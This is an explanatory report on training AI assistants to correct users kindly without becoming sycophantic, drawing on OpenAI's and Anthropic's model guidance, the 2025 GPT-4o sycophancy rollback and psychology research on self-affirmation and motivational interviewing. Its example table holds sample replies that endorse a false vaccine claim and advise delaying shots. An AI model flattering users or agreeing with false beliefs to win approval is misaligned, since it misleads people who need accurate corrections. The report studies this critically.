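# Acknowledging the user while disagreeing: the evidence for a design target for honest AI assistants

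## What it means to disagree while acknowledging the other person

Validating disagreement means correcting someone plainly while showing that their feelings, worries or reasoning are understandable. Counselors and doctors practiced versions of it long before anyone considered teaching it to a machine. It now interests people who build AI assistants, chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that run on large language models, because these models tend to tell users what they want to hear instead of giving their best judgement, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If an assistant could be kind to a mistaken user without agreeing, some of the pressure toward sycophancy might go away, but whether it would is an open question.

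### Substance and delivery

Any reply to a mistaken claim has a substance and a delivery. The substance is what the reply implies about whether the claim is true and what to do next. The delivery is how it treats the person who made the claim. Acknowledgement, which therapists call validation, is part of delivery. It shows that a feeling, concern or line of reasoning is understandable, without suggesting that the claim is true. Endorsement is part of substance, because it states or implies that the claim is true or that the person acted rightly. The two are easy to confuse in everyday English, where "that makes sense" can mean "I see how you got there" or "I agree," and a worried reader may well hear the second. Psychologists also study conversational receptiveness, which is wording that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view.

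Suppose a frightened parent writes to an assistant that their daughter was vaccinated that morning and now has a fever because the vaccine overloaded her immune system. The claim about her immune system is false. Fever is a common and usually brief reaction to vaccination, and it comes from an immune system that is responding normally. The assistant's reply can be correct or incorrect, and it can acknowledge the parent or dismiss them, which gives four possible replies. This report uses those four replies as its example from here on.

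| Name | Substance | Delivery | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating disagreement | Correct | Acknowledging | "A fever on the night after a shot is frightening, and it is natural to suspect the last thing that happened to her. But the vaccine has not overloaded her immune system. Fever is a common sign that the immune system is responding, and it usually passes in a day or two. Call a doctor if she is under three months old, if the fever is high or lasts longer, or if she is hard to wake." |
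| Blunt correction | Correct | Dismissive | "That is a myth, and a minute's reading would have told you so. The vaccine has not overloaded her immune system. Fever is a common sign that the immune system is responding, and it usually passes in a day or two. Call a doctor if she is under three months old, if the fever is high or lasts longer, or if she is hard to wake." |
| Warm agreement | Incorrect | Acknowledging | "A fever on the night after a shot is frightening, and it is natural to suspect the last thing that happened to her. You are right: the vaccine has overloaded her immune system. Hold off on her next shots." |
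| Cold agreement | Incorrect | Dismissive | "Obviously the vaccine has overloaded her immune system, and a minute's reading would have warned you. Hold off on her next shots." |

Both correct replies deliberately contain the same facts and the same advice about the doctor, so if parents respond to them differently, the delivery must be the reason. Real messages are seldom matched this closely. A kinder message is often also longer and gives more reasons, so nobody can tell whether the kindness or the reasons caused the effect. A plain correction, with neither the sympathy nor the jab about a minute's reading, would fall between the two replies in tone. It is usually a fairer comparison for the sympathetic reply, because doing better than an insulting reply may only show that insults hurt.

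Cold agreement is worth including because it shows that a model can give in to a user without saying anything kind, even though few assistants are both rude and wrong.

### Where sycophancy begins

Warmth alone, then, does not make a reply sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions, all of which a reply must meet to count as sycophantic. The user must give a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a flattering view of themselves. The model must shift toward that cue, and the shift must damage what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance by weakening the reply's factual grounding, leaving a premise unexamined or dropping a correction the user needed.

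In all four cases, the cue is the parent's message. Warm agreement is sycophantic because it moves toward the cue and gives up the correction. Cold agreement is sycophantic for the same reason, even though it is rude. Blunt correction does not move toward the cue. Validating disagreement moves partway by acknowledging the parent's fear without losing accuracy, a combination that Li and colleagues class as appropriate empathy.

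Their second condition is hard to apply because a single reply cannot show whether the model's judgement shifted. A model that had learned the overload story as fact would give the same wrong answer to anyone who asked, without deferring to them. To find out whether the parent's opinion changed the answer, a researcher has to ask the same question without the opinion, or with the opposite one, and compare the answers. This comparison tests for substantive deference, which is a change in the model's judgement caused by the user's stated view or wishes rather than by evidence. If the parent had instead described a new symptom that pointed to a different diagnosis, changing the answer would have been reasonable.

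Social sycophancy is a wider term that covers excessive praise, reassurance, indirectness or acceptance of the user's framing, whether or not the model's judgement changes. ELEPHANT, a benchmark for social sycophancy, measures emotional validation, among other things. Li and colleagues object that validation does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. They use the term "affective over-alignment" only for praise, validation or hedging that distorts the user's understanding.

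A fifth reply to the parent falls into that category: "So many parents worry about this. Every child reacts differently, and you know her best." Nothing in it is false, but it doesn't correct the parent, whose belief stays the same. Softening the delivery has removed the substance, so the two are harder to separate in practice than in the table, and validating disagreement needs a stricter standard than the absence of falsehoods. One workable check is to ask a reader afterward what the assistant thinks of the overload claim. If the reader cannot answer, the correction was not clear. It is still uncertain how consistently people can apply the three-condition rule to borderline replies like this one, because the rule has been tried on only 48 items and the evidence is reported as preliminary.

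Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw nearly the same boundary in terms of well-being. They define sycophancy as unjustified agreement or endorsement, and they separate empathic support from endorsing a belief or a course of action. They also raise a problem that no definition can settle, which is that a reader may take acknowledgement as endorsement even when the writer doesn't intend it. In press accounts of users whose delusions grew over long conversations with chatbots, relatives who read the transcripts said the users had taken ordinary supportive language as part of their evidence that the assistant agreed. These accounts cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that it can, and that the risk is probably highest with the people who most need a correction.

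### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance now rests on five values: the model should serve what people actually intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. A user may ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a wish from what it thinks the user wants to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarizes the rule as not telling people what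 the model thinks they want to hear. In the terms used above, OpenAI lets delivery follow the user's tastes but tries to stop substance from following them.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old and quotes a passage that warns against two opposite failures. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need help, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants becomes paternalistic. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can mention the likely regret, but the user decides whether to send the email.

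Mowshowitz also objects that the "style guidance" OpenAI deleted included material on kindness and loving humanity, which Mowshowitz does not consider matters of style. If kindness is style, an assistant owes the frightened parent only a correct answer, and sympathy is optional, for users who like it. The remaining support for sympathy in the Spec is the value of care, which OpenAI explains partly as attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

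Two earlier versions dealt more specifically with messages like the parent's. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 change that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. In February 2025, OpenAI wanted the assistant to act as a firm sounding board and stop doling out praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*.

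In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to be "diplomatically honest" and never dishonest for the sake of diplomacy. Claude may choose what to emphasize and may frame hard news with compassion, but it should not mislead. Anthropic counts deliberate vagueness meant to placate someone as a failure of honesty, so the fifth reply to the parent would break the rule just as warm agreement would. Of the two companies' texts, this one comes closer to describing validating disagreement explicitly.

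All of this is aspirational, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI has built to measure the gap.

### Four claims that can fail separately

The case for validating disagreement as a design target bundles together four claims:

1. This delivery makes people readier to accept correct counterevidence.
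2. Models can learn it without becoming deferential.
3. Users like it enough that their approval stops rewarding agreement.
4. It influences people without manipulating them.

People often cite evidence for one of them as though it supported the rest. For example, a finding that people prefer warm corrections doesn't show whether anybody changed their mind.

Testing the claim about readiness to accept evidence requires comparing validating disagreement with a plainer correction that has the same facts. The test has to measure belief or behavior, because parents might well find the assistant nicer and still cancel the next appointment. Researchers usually report such differences as standardized effect sizes, which can be compared across studies that use different scales. The most familiar, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure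 of how much individual scores vary. If parents rate their acceptance of a correction from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, a five-point advantage is a *d* of 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that the average reader of the better message scores higher than about 58 percent of those who read the other one.

The word "correct" matters in that claim. If acknowledgement increased parents' belief in validating disagreement and warm agreement equally, it would help a mistaken assistant persuade them as much as it helped an accurate one. Its value would then depend entirely on how often the assistant was right. Testing this requires an experiment that includes both the false replies and the true ones.

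The second claim concerns models, and it depends on how developers train them. After a model has learned to predict text from a large collection of writing, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains it further on examples of good replies so that it becomes more likely to write similar ones. They then use reinforcement learning from ratings, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, people or automated systems score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Either method could in principle teach a model to write the first reply in the table. But most human writing that is warm toward a person also agrees with that person, so a model that learns to write warmly may also learn to agree. Warmth training, which means further training on friendlier replies or on rewards for empathy, has made some models less accurate.

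To check for this, researchers need to score thousands of replies, and they often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' output against written rules. Li and colleagues point out that broad criteria such as overall quality or helpfulness may leave the social side of a reply largely unspecified. A judge using such criteria could mark down validating disagreement for its sympathy, or pass the fifth reply because it contains no error.

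A model that contradicted every user would never endorse a false claim, but it would also reject every true one, so a low rate of agreement is not enough either. Two measures distinguish such a model from one that judges well. Discrimination is how well a model's endorsements separate cases that deserve them from cases that don't, and the criterion is how readily it endorses anything. Training that only makes a model more reluctant to endorse things changes the criterion but not discrimination.

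For the third claim, the relevant alternative is warm agreement, because a model seeking approval would write that instead. Anderson and colleagues argue that raters who judge one reply at a time favor replies that soothe in the moment, and that models trained on those judgments learn to conflate empathic support with endorsement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days of its release.

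This third claim is demanding, as a simple example shows. Suppose raters give two points for acknowledgement and one point for agreement, and the points add up. Blunt correction then scores 0, cold agreement 1, validating disagreement 2 and warm agreement 3. Validating disagreement beats both replies that lack acknowledgement, but a model free to choose any of the four still scores highest by agreeing warmly, even when the user is wrong, because acknowledgement earns the same two points either way. For raters to stop rewarding agreement, acknowledgement would have to make people mind the disagreement less, so that the gap between the two acknowledging replies closes.

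The gap may not have to close completely. OpenAI combines many reward signals, including correctness, and a correctness signal can more easily outweigh a smaller gap. This weaker claim is more plausible, but it makes success depend on how a developer weights its signals as well as on what users like. Anderson and colleagues propose changing the objective itself by having developers offer an opt-in mode trained and evaluated on later outcomes, such as regret or progress toward a goal. A parent rating replies a month after the fever might prefer a different one from the one they would have chosen that night.

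The fourth claim could fail even if the other three held. Even if validating disagreement works on the parent, a model has learned it perfectly and everyone likes it, it might work for a bad reason. The parent might accept the correction because the explanation of fever was convincing and the sympathy had calmed them enough to take it in. Or they might accept it because they felt liked and did not want to spoil that, in which case the same technique would have worked for any message. Developers forbid manipulation, but they may not be able to tell from a reply's wording alone which of these happened. The sympathy in the first reply is at least true, since a fever at night is frightening and it is natural to suspect the most recent event. An assistant that gave every user the same sentence, whatever they had written, would be harder to defend.

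## Laboratory experiments on self-affirmation and criticism

Self-affirmation theory, which the psychologist Claude Steele set out in 1988, gives one reason to expect that acknowledging users will help them accept a correction. According to the theory, people often reject evidence to protect their opinion of themselves, and they become more open to it after reflecting on something else they value. Early experiments were encouraging, but larger ones in politics have mostly found little or no effect. Participants also usually write a short essay about their own values, which is very different from reading a kind sentence in an assistant's reply. Research on "wise feedback," in which a teacher explains the reason for criticizing a pupil, is closer to what an assistant could write, but its samples are small.

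### Why people might defend a false belief

Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, start from the idea that a belief can be part of a person's identity. A supporter of the death penalty may believe that it deters murder partly because that belief fits their identity as a conservative. Accepting evidence that it does not would then mean losing a source of self-respect as well as changing an opinion.

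The supporter can deal with this threat directly, by finding fault with the evidence or deciding that the researchers are biased. But people draw their self-worth from many places, so the supporter can also deal with it indirectly, by thinking about being a good friend or a valued employee. The supporter's self-worth then depends less on the belief about deterrence, which makes it easier to read the evidence fairly.

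Self-affirmation theory makes the distinctive prediction that thinking about an unrelated source of worth, such as being a good friend, is enough to make people less defensive. In its simplest form, cognitive dissonance theory attributes the discomfort to the inconsistency between the belief and the evidence, which feeling like a good friend doesn't resolve. Older research found that people with high self-esteem tended to resist persuasion more, which suggested that affirmation would make people more resistant. An experiment can therefore distinguish these accounts.

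The standard treatment is a writing exercise. In *Going Along Versus Getting it Right*, Binning, Brick and colleagues gave participants a list of 11 values, such as sense of humor, athletics, creativity, and relations with friends and family. Participants picked the value that mattered most to them and wrote a few sentences about a time when it was important. A comparison group picked the value that mattered least to them and explained why somebody else might care about it. Researchers leave out values linked to the disputed issue. For instance, Cohen and colleagues dropped religion and family values from their list when the issue was the death penalty.

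### The experiments that made the case

In their first experiment, Cohen and colleagues studied 72 students with strong views for or against the death penalty. Some wrote for up to 13 minutes about a trait or value they prized, while the others listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. Each student then read a four-page scientific report that contradicted their view. The students who had written about a trait or value responded more favorably on a combined measure of their opinions about the report's authors and the death penalty's effectiveness. But their overall attitude toward the death penalty moved hardly any further than the other students' (1.74 points versus 1.56 on a 13-point scale).

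The second experiment used a stronger treatment on 80 students, and this time attitudes did change. The students took a test of "social perceptiveness." The experimenter then told the affirmation group that they had done extraordinarily well, with 22 of 25 answers correct and a score in the top 5 percent. The others heard nothing about their results. Affirmed students moved 1.93 points toward the report on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.25 points for the rest. About 62 percent of affirmed students moved by two points or more, versus 40 percent of the others. The effect was medium-sized (*d* of roughly 0.5), but with so small a sample, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.9. The praise concerned a skill unrelated to the death penalty, but it was staged, so an honest assistant could not copy it.

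A third experiment had 64 students do the writing exercise after giving them a debate about abortion. Students rated the debater on their own side more highly than the opponent, and affirmation shrank the gap from 1.74 points to 1.00 on a nine-point scale. Most of the change came from students judging their own side's debater more harshly. Their opinion of the opponent rose slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. If the same thing happened in a chat, affirmation might make users less sure of their own argument without making the assistant's argument more convincing.

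Another problem with treating the death penalty results as evidence about corrections is that the researchers invented the reports. Supporters read that murder rates had risen in 12 of 14 states after those states adopted the death penalty, and opponents read that the rates had fallen. Affirmation made students more receptive to whichever invented finding they received, so it would also help a mistaken assistant persuade users. However, Binning and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Correll, Spencer and Zanna in which affirmed participants were more sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments about the death penalty. If that finding is solid, affirmation would help good corrections more than bad ones.

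Binning and colleagues tested whether affirmed people follow evidence or popular opinion. In mid-2009 they showed 115 Democrats a news article that described President Obama as either soaring or sinking in the polls. Unaffirmed participants followed the polls, rating Obama 7.51 out of 9 after reading that he was soaring and 6.37 after reading that he was sinking. Affirmed participants gave almost the same rating either way (7.09 and 6.98). A second experiment, with 159 Republicans in early 2010, added articles about the actual state of the economy. Unaffirmed participants followed the polls and ignored the economic data, while affirmed participants did the reverse.

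This second result is the closest in the early literature to what a designer of honest assistants would want, because affirmation made people follow facts and not just whatever message came next. But one detail from the first experiment fits the theory badly. When participants divided an imaginary $10,000 between the parties, affirmed Democrats gave their own party more when Obama was falling in the polls ($7,575) than when he was rising ($5,950). If affirmation merely freed people from the polls' influence, the two amounts should have been about equal.

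### Larger tests, weaker results

All of these experiments gave evidence to every group, so they could not compare what affirmation adds with what the evidence does by itself. Nyhan and Reifler (2017) varied the two separately in *The roles of information deficits and identity threat*. In October 2008 they asked 1,000 Americans whether insurgent attacks in Iraq had gone up or down after the United States sent more troops. Attacks had fallen sharply, which was unwelcome news for people who wanted to withdraw. Some participants did the values exercise, some saw a graph of the decline, some got both and some got neither. The table gives the estimated share of withdrawal supporters who wrongly believed that attacks had increased or stayed the same.

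| | No graph | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| No affirmation | 56% | 33% |
| Affirmation | 40% | 38% |

Affirmation lowered the error rate among people who saw no graph. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that some of them already half knew the right answer and found it uncomfortable to admit. But validating disagreement always includes the correction, so the right column is the relevant one. There, the error rate was slightly higher with affirmation, but the difference was not significant.

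Their second experiment, on job growth under Obama, had similar results. The effect Nyhan and Reifler expected among people who disapproved of Obama's economic record did not appear. Among disapprovers who also called the economy the country's most important issue, affirmation cut the error rate from 93 to 69 percent, again only among those who had not seen the graph. They found this subgroup after the main analysis had failed, so this result is exploratory.

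The third experiment, on global warming, produced the only result that resembles the theory's prediction. Among strong Republicans, about half thought global warming was "just a theory" whether or not they saw a graph of rising temperatures, but the share fell to 33 percent among those who saw the graph after the self-affirmation exercise. Among other Republicans, affirmation seemed to weaken the graph's effect. Even if both effects are real, a treatment that helps one group and hinders a similar one is hard to build into an assistant.

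Only the graph worked consistently in all three experiments. In the third, it also reduced mistakes about temperature more than a paragraph with the same information did. Clearer evidence therefore looks like a better use of a developer's limited effort than affirmation, and this makes AI dialogues that offer only facts a serious alternative to sympathetic ones.

*Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest test in politics. In March 2018, Lyons asked researchers for unpublished studies of self-affirmation and politics, regardless of their results, and included them all. The studies came from eight teams, with samples of 130 to 3,799 people. Outcomes included factual beliefs, conspiracy beliefs, hostility toward the other party and judgments of news stories. Lyons and colleagues put every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1 and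 looked for an extra effect among the people whom the theory expects to feel most threatened. The pooled estimate of this extra effect was 0.00, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.006. On a 100-point scale, that interval is consistent with an average extra benefit of about one point at most.

This is strong evidence against a general effect on political attitudes, but weaker evidence about corrections. Five of the eight teams gave participants no new information after the exercise, so they tested whether affirmation alone softens people's views. The other three include Nyhan and Reifler, so their experiments are not separate support for the pooled result. A call for unpublished work may also attract failures, since successes are easier to publish. And the teams applied the method to new questions rather than repeating the older experiments exactly, so they may have left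 out something affirmation needs to work.

Still, the older experiments look weak by comparison. Lyons and colleagues list 13 earlier political experiments, with samples of 35 to 509 people. Most of the key results are interactions, meaning that affirmation worked only for some people or under some conditions, and those conditions changed from one experiment to the next. Detecting interactions reliably takes large samples. If affirmation did nothing, the chances of seeing such a result in the three Obama experiments would be 1.8, 4.7 and 4.3 percent. All three are below the usual 5 percent cutoff, but two only just, and real effects in adequately large studies usually fall further below it. One of the 13 found that affirmation polarized people, strengthening environmental motives among participants with a positive ecological outlook and weakening them among those with a negative one.

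Outside politics, the results are mixed. Many schools have tried values-writing to help pupils who face negative stereotypes. A 2023 meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Self-Affirmation Interventions in Educational Settings*, found a small average benefit for grades, relationships and well-being, with wide variation and several minimal or null results in recent years. Lyons and colleagues cite two large replications, by Protzko and Aronson in 2016 and Hanselman and colleagues in 2017, as signs that the effect is "fragile," but they also cite a 2018 study by Borman and colleagues as counterevidence. They also mention evidence of publication bias in other parts of the field, which would make the published averages too high.

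Health messages are closer to the case of the feverish child, and reviews of affirmation research in that area are more favorable. According to *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents*, the reviews conclude that affirmed people appraise threatening health information more dispassionately. This has usually led to greater acceptance, but mainly because researchers chose sound messages that a fair-minded reader ought to accept. When official advice describes an ideal that most people consider unreasonable, a calmer reader may be less persuaded by it. This effect would be desirable in an assistant, since users would judge its corrections on their merits. The evidence on vaccination is less encouraging. In 2017, Reavis and colleagues tested whether affirmation changed how people responded to an article correcting the myth that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes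 autism. Lyons and colleagues cite the study as a reason to doubt that affirmation works uniformly.

### Criticism with a reason attached

Research on wise feedback addresses a different problem, distrust of the critic. A pupil who gets an essay back covered in corrections may wonder whether the teacher wants to help or simply has a low opinion of them. Black pupils with White teachers have more reason to wonder, because the teacher may be racially biased. The remedy is to make the critic's motive clear.

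In *The Mentor's Dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) studied how Black and White college students responded to largely negative comments on their essays from a White reviewer. Some students got only the criticism, others also got general praise for the essay, and a third group read that the reviewer was applying high standards and believed they could meet them. Among Black students, this last message reduced suspicion of bias and raised motivation to revise.

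*Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2013) reviews these experiments and reports that Black students responded no better to criticism that opened with praise than to criticism by itself. Neither half of the successful message worked alone either. High standards without the assurance left students worried about falling short, and the assurance without high standards could sound as though the reviewer expected only mediocre work. The finding about praise matters for assistants because opening with a compliment is probably the most common way to soften a correction.

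Yeager and colleagues then tested the idea in classrooms. Forty-four seventh-grade pupils, half of them Black and half White, wrote essays about a personal hero, and their White teachers marked the drafts as usual. The researchers attached one of two handwritten notes to each essay. One said that the teacher was giving comments because of "very high expectations" and knew that the pupil could reach them. The other said only that the comments were meant as feedback. Neither the pupils nor the teachers knew who got which note.

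Among Black pupils, 64 percent of those with the first note revised their essay, compared with 27 percent of those with the second. The main analysis adjusts for gender, teacher and first-draft score, which changes the figures to 71 and 17 percent. The raw percentages match 7 out of 11 pupils and 3 out of 11, a difference of four pupils. White pupils also revised more often with the first note (82 percent against 64), but that difference was not significant. The difference between the two groups' responses to the notes was far from significant, so the experiment does not establish that the first note worked better for Black pupils, although the theory predicts it.

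The following year, another 44 pupils had to submit a revision. Black pupils' final essays averaged 11.5 out of 15 with the high-expectations note, against 9.3 with the neutral note. Pupils of both races also made about twice as many of their teachers' suggested corrections when they got the high-expectations note. This may be the most relevant finding of the two experiments for an assistant, because it measures whether people acted on criticism that stayed as tough as before.

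Later evidence is limited. *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) tested a similar message on 94 undergraduates and did not replicate the earlier results. Trust in instructors was already high in both groups, so the message may have had little suspicion to remove. That explanation fits the theory, but explanations like it can be used to defend any theory after a failed replication. A 2017 follow-up was more positive. The University of Texas College of Liberal Arts reports that pupils who received wise feedback had fewer discipline incidents the next year and were more likely to enroll in college. These are large consequences for one handwritten note, which is a reason to repeat the study with many more pupils.

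Even researchers who promote the method describe the earlier field experiments as small-scale. In *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback*, Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025) describe an online course they developed to teach teachers the method. Their largest pilot, of 36 teachers, examined how the teachers engaged with the course and how confident they felt afterward, so it does not show whether their pupils learned more.

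### A sentence in a chat

How much of this applies to the parent who thinks a vaccine has overloaded their daughter's immune system depends first on what the belief means to the parent. A parent who is simply scared and has guessed wrong may have no self-image to defend, in which case self-affirmation theory gives no reason to expect a benefit. The theory better fits a parent who has argued against vaccines for years. *The route to improve the effectiveness of negative PSAs*, a study of public service announcements, notes that affirmation does not reduce the threat when the threatened part of a person's identity matters little to them, or when the affirmed part matters less than the threatened one.

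Even for a committed opponent of vaccines, a sympathetic sentence is a poor match for the self-affirmation exercise. "A fever on the night after a shot is frightening" is about the event in dispute and does not remind the parent of anything else they are proud of. Complimenting them with "You are clearly a careful parent" is also a poor match, because being wrong about vaccines would call that carefulness into question. The compliment therefore appeals to a value like those Cohen and colleagues took off their list. An assistant that followed the theory would have to ask the parent to write about friendship or music before discussing the fever, which would be unreasonable when they are up at midnight with a sick child. Counselors who talk with hesitant parents do use a step they call affirmation, but it is part of the conversation, not a separate essay.

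Participants in the experiments chose a value and wrote about it in their own words, whereas a user only reads the sympathy an assistant has written. Cohen and colleagues also disguised the exercise as a memory test, because earlier research had found that people resist more when they know someone is trying to persuade them. In a chat, the sympathy appears next to the correction, so a suspicious user can easily guess its purpose. Sympathy therefore needs its own experiments, because neither the successes nor the failures of values-writing can show whether it works.

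Praising the disputed belief is not self-affirmation. Self-affirmation works, if it works, by making the belief less important to the person's self-worth. Suppose the assistant tries to win the parent over before correcting them by saying, "You are right to distrust what doctors say about vaccines." That praise makes the belief more important to the parent's self-worth, and it endorses part of the mistake. The theory behind the affirmation experiments therefore counts against such flattery.

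Wise feedback transfers to chat somewhat better, since it was a single sentence that left the criticism intact. A comparable line for the parent might be, "I'm going through the evidence in detail because you can weigh it for yourself." A corrected user may well wonder whether the assistant takes them for a fool, and this line addresses that doubt. But the pupils already had an assignment to improve, while the parent did not ask for corrections, and revising an essay is easier than giving up a belief.

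The message also has to be credible. Yeager and colleagues included only pupils with average grades of B or C, because they thought a note about high expectations would seem insincere to a pupil who was failing. A teacher who has read a pupil's work all year has some grounds for saying "I know you can do this," but an assistant that has just met the user has almost none. If it says the same thing to everyone, users will presumably learn to skip it. *Selective (dis)honesty*, an experiment on feedback between people, provides some support for this worry. Participants rated someone who gave honest feedback to everybody as more trustworthy than someone who gave overly positive feedback, even if only to a recipient who coped badly with criticism.

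## Trials of motivational interviewing and empathetic refutation

Motivational interviewing resembles a chat with an assistant more than writing an essay about values does, because the counselor acknowledges the person while they discuss the disputed subject. Counselors draw out people's own reasons for change and avoid confrontation, and the method has small effects on behavior such as heavy drinking. But they do not refute false beliefs. A newer method, the Empathetic Refutational Interview, adds a refutation, which makes it the closest human model of acknowledging someone while disagreeing with them. In experiments so far, people approve more of a refutation that comes with acknowledgement, but the experiments have not shown that acknowledgement changes more minds.

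### Letting the other person make the case

The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing for people with alcohol and drug problems. Many of these clients are ambivalent, wanting both to stop drinking and to carry on. A counselor who sees the damage feels an urge to set the client straight, which practitioners call the righting reflex. But the client already knows both sides. If the counselor argues for stopping, the client is likely to answer with reasons to keep drinking, and people who hear themselves defend a habit may become more attached to it. The counselor therefore tries to get the client to voice the reasons for stopping. Practitioners call such statements change talk, and they call arguments for staying the same sustain talk.

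Fasce, Mustață and colleagues (2025), in *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*, list four core skills. A nurse talking to the parent of the feverish girl might use them like this:

- **Open question:** "What worries you most about her next shots?"
- **Affirmation:** "You have been up with her all night."
- **Reflection:** "You wanted to protect her, and tonight it feels as though the shot did the opposite."
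- **Summary:** "The fever scared you, and you also told me that measles scares you."

The summary repeats the parent's own reason for vaccinating, which is the kind of remark the nurse has been listening for. The nurse then asks permission to explain: "Would it help if I told you what we know about fevers after a shot?" Asking first matters because people often resist when they feel someone is imposing a view on them. The nurse gives a short explanation that addresses the parent's worry, asks what the parent makes of it, and accepts that the decision belongs to the parent.

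Motivational interviewing suits ambivalence about behavior better than false beliefs. Few drinkers need to be told that alcohol is bad for them. But the parent's only doubt about vaccines may be the mistaken idea that one has overloaded the girl's immune system, and the nurse can't draw out an explanation of fever that the parent has never heard. The nurse can offer that explanation, but Fasce and colleagues note that refutation is not part of the method. The parent might therefore learn that fever is common after a shot and still believe that the vaccine overloaded the girl's immune system.

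Avoiding arguments can also lead to agreeing with false beliefs. One Romanian doctor trained in motivational interviewing told Fasce and colleagues about deciding never to contradict a patient again. The doctor now starts with "Yes, it's true" and then mentions that there is another side. When the patient's belief is false, that opening endorses it. This is only one doctor's account, and the trainers may not have intended this habit, but an assistant that learned the method from examples could easily pick it up.

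### How well the counseling works

The large research literature on motivational interviewing is mostly about addiction and health habits. Lundahl and colleagues (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing*, pooled 119 studies. The average effect was small, at 0.28 standard deviations, against weak comparisons such as a waiting list, and 0.09 against other specific treatments, which was not significant. Frost and colleagues (2018) reviewed later meta-analyses and rated most of the evidence as low or very low in quality. The better evidence pointed to small and mostly short-term benefits for a few outcomes, including heavy drinking and physical activity.

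Vaccination has received less attention. *Addressing vaccine hesitancy*, a systematic review comparing motivational and educational approaches, covers 108 studies of education and only 10 of motivational interviewing or similar methods. A UK government rapid review, *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of intervention strategies to increase vaccination uptake*, describes the combined evidence on the two approaches as mixed.

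The comparison with confrontation is older and rests on few people. In 1993, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a confrontational counselor, a client-centered one or a waiting list. Clients resisted the confrontational counselors more, but the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. However, the more a therapist had confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later. Confrontation may have increased drinking, or the clients who were least ready to change may have provoked more confrontation. Confrontational counseling also resembles the blunt correction in the opening example more than a plain one, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether sympathy improves on plain speaking.

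If the theory is right, change talk should predict who changes. Magill and colleagues (2014) pooled studies that had coded recorded sessions, and found that clients produced more change talk when their counselors used the method's skills more. The amount of change talk did not predict later behavior, but clients who produced more sustain talk, arguing for staying the same, did worse afterward. These are correlations, and clients who argue for drinking may already intend to keep drinking. Still, the results support the advice not to provoke counterarguments more than the idea that people talk themselves into changing. An assistant could follow that advice and still correct the user.

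### Adding a refutation

The Empathetic Refutational Interview came out of JITSUVAX, an EU-funded project to help health workers answer misinformation about vaccines. Its designers combined listening and affirmation, borrowed from motivational interviewing, with research on correcting misconceptions. They assume that an argument against vaccines often stems from an "attitude root", an underlying cause such as fear, distrust, religious belief or political identity. Two patients may both say that vaccines are unnecessary, one because he distrusts drug companies and the other because she believes in natural remedies, so the same reply may not work for both.

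The interview has four steps:

1. Elicit the person's concerns with open questions, and listen for the attitude root.
2. Affirm the concern or the root as far as honesty allows.
3. Refute the misconception by explaining why it is wrong and offering a correct explanation in its place, without attacking the root.
4. Inform the person about vaccines more generally.

Affirming the root without endorsing the argument takes some care. Holford (2022), in *Report on Experiments to develop empathetic refutational interview*, gives the example of a patient who thinks that doctors overuse vaccines. The doctor can truthfully agree that doctors sometimes overprescribe medicines and still disagree about vaccines. The validating reply to the parent has much the same structure, but it skips the first step, and the assistant has to guess why the parent believes the overload story.

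Some of the project's own affirmations come close to endorsing the patient's view instead of just acknowledging it. When a fictional patient named Tom claims that the authorities are lying about vaccines, the doctor begins by granting that people aren't always told the whole truth. That is true in general, but someone who shares Tom's suspicions could take it as a concession.

### What affirmation added

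*The Empathetic Refutational Interview to tackle vaccine misconceptions* (Holford and three colleagues, 2024) reports four randomized online experiments from 2022 that tested the steps with 2,545 participants in total.

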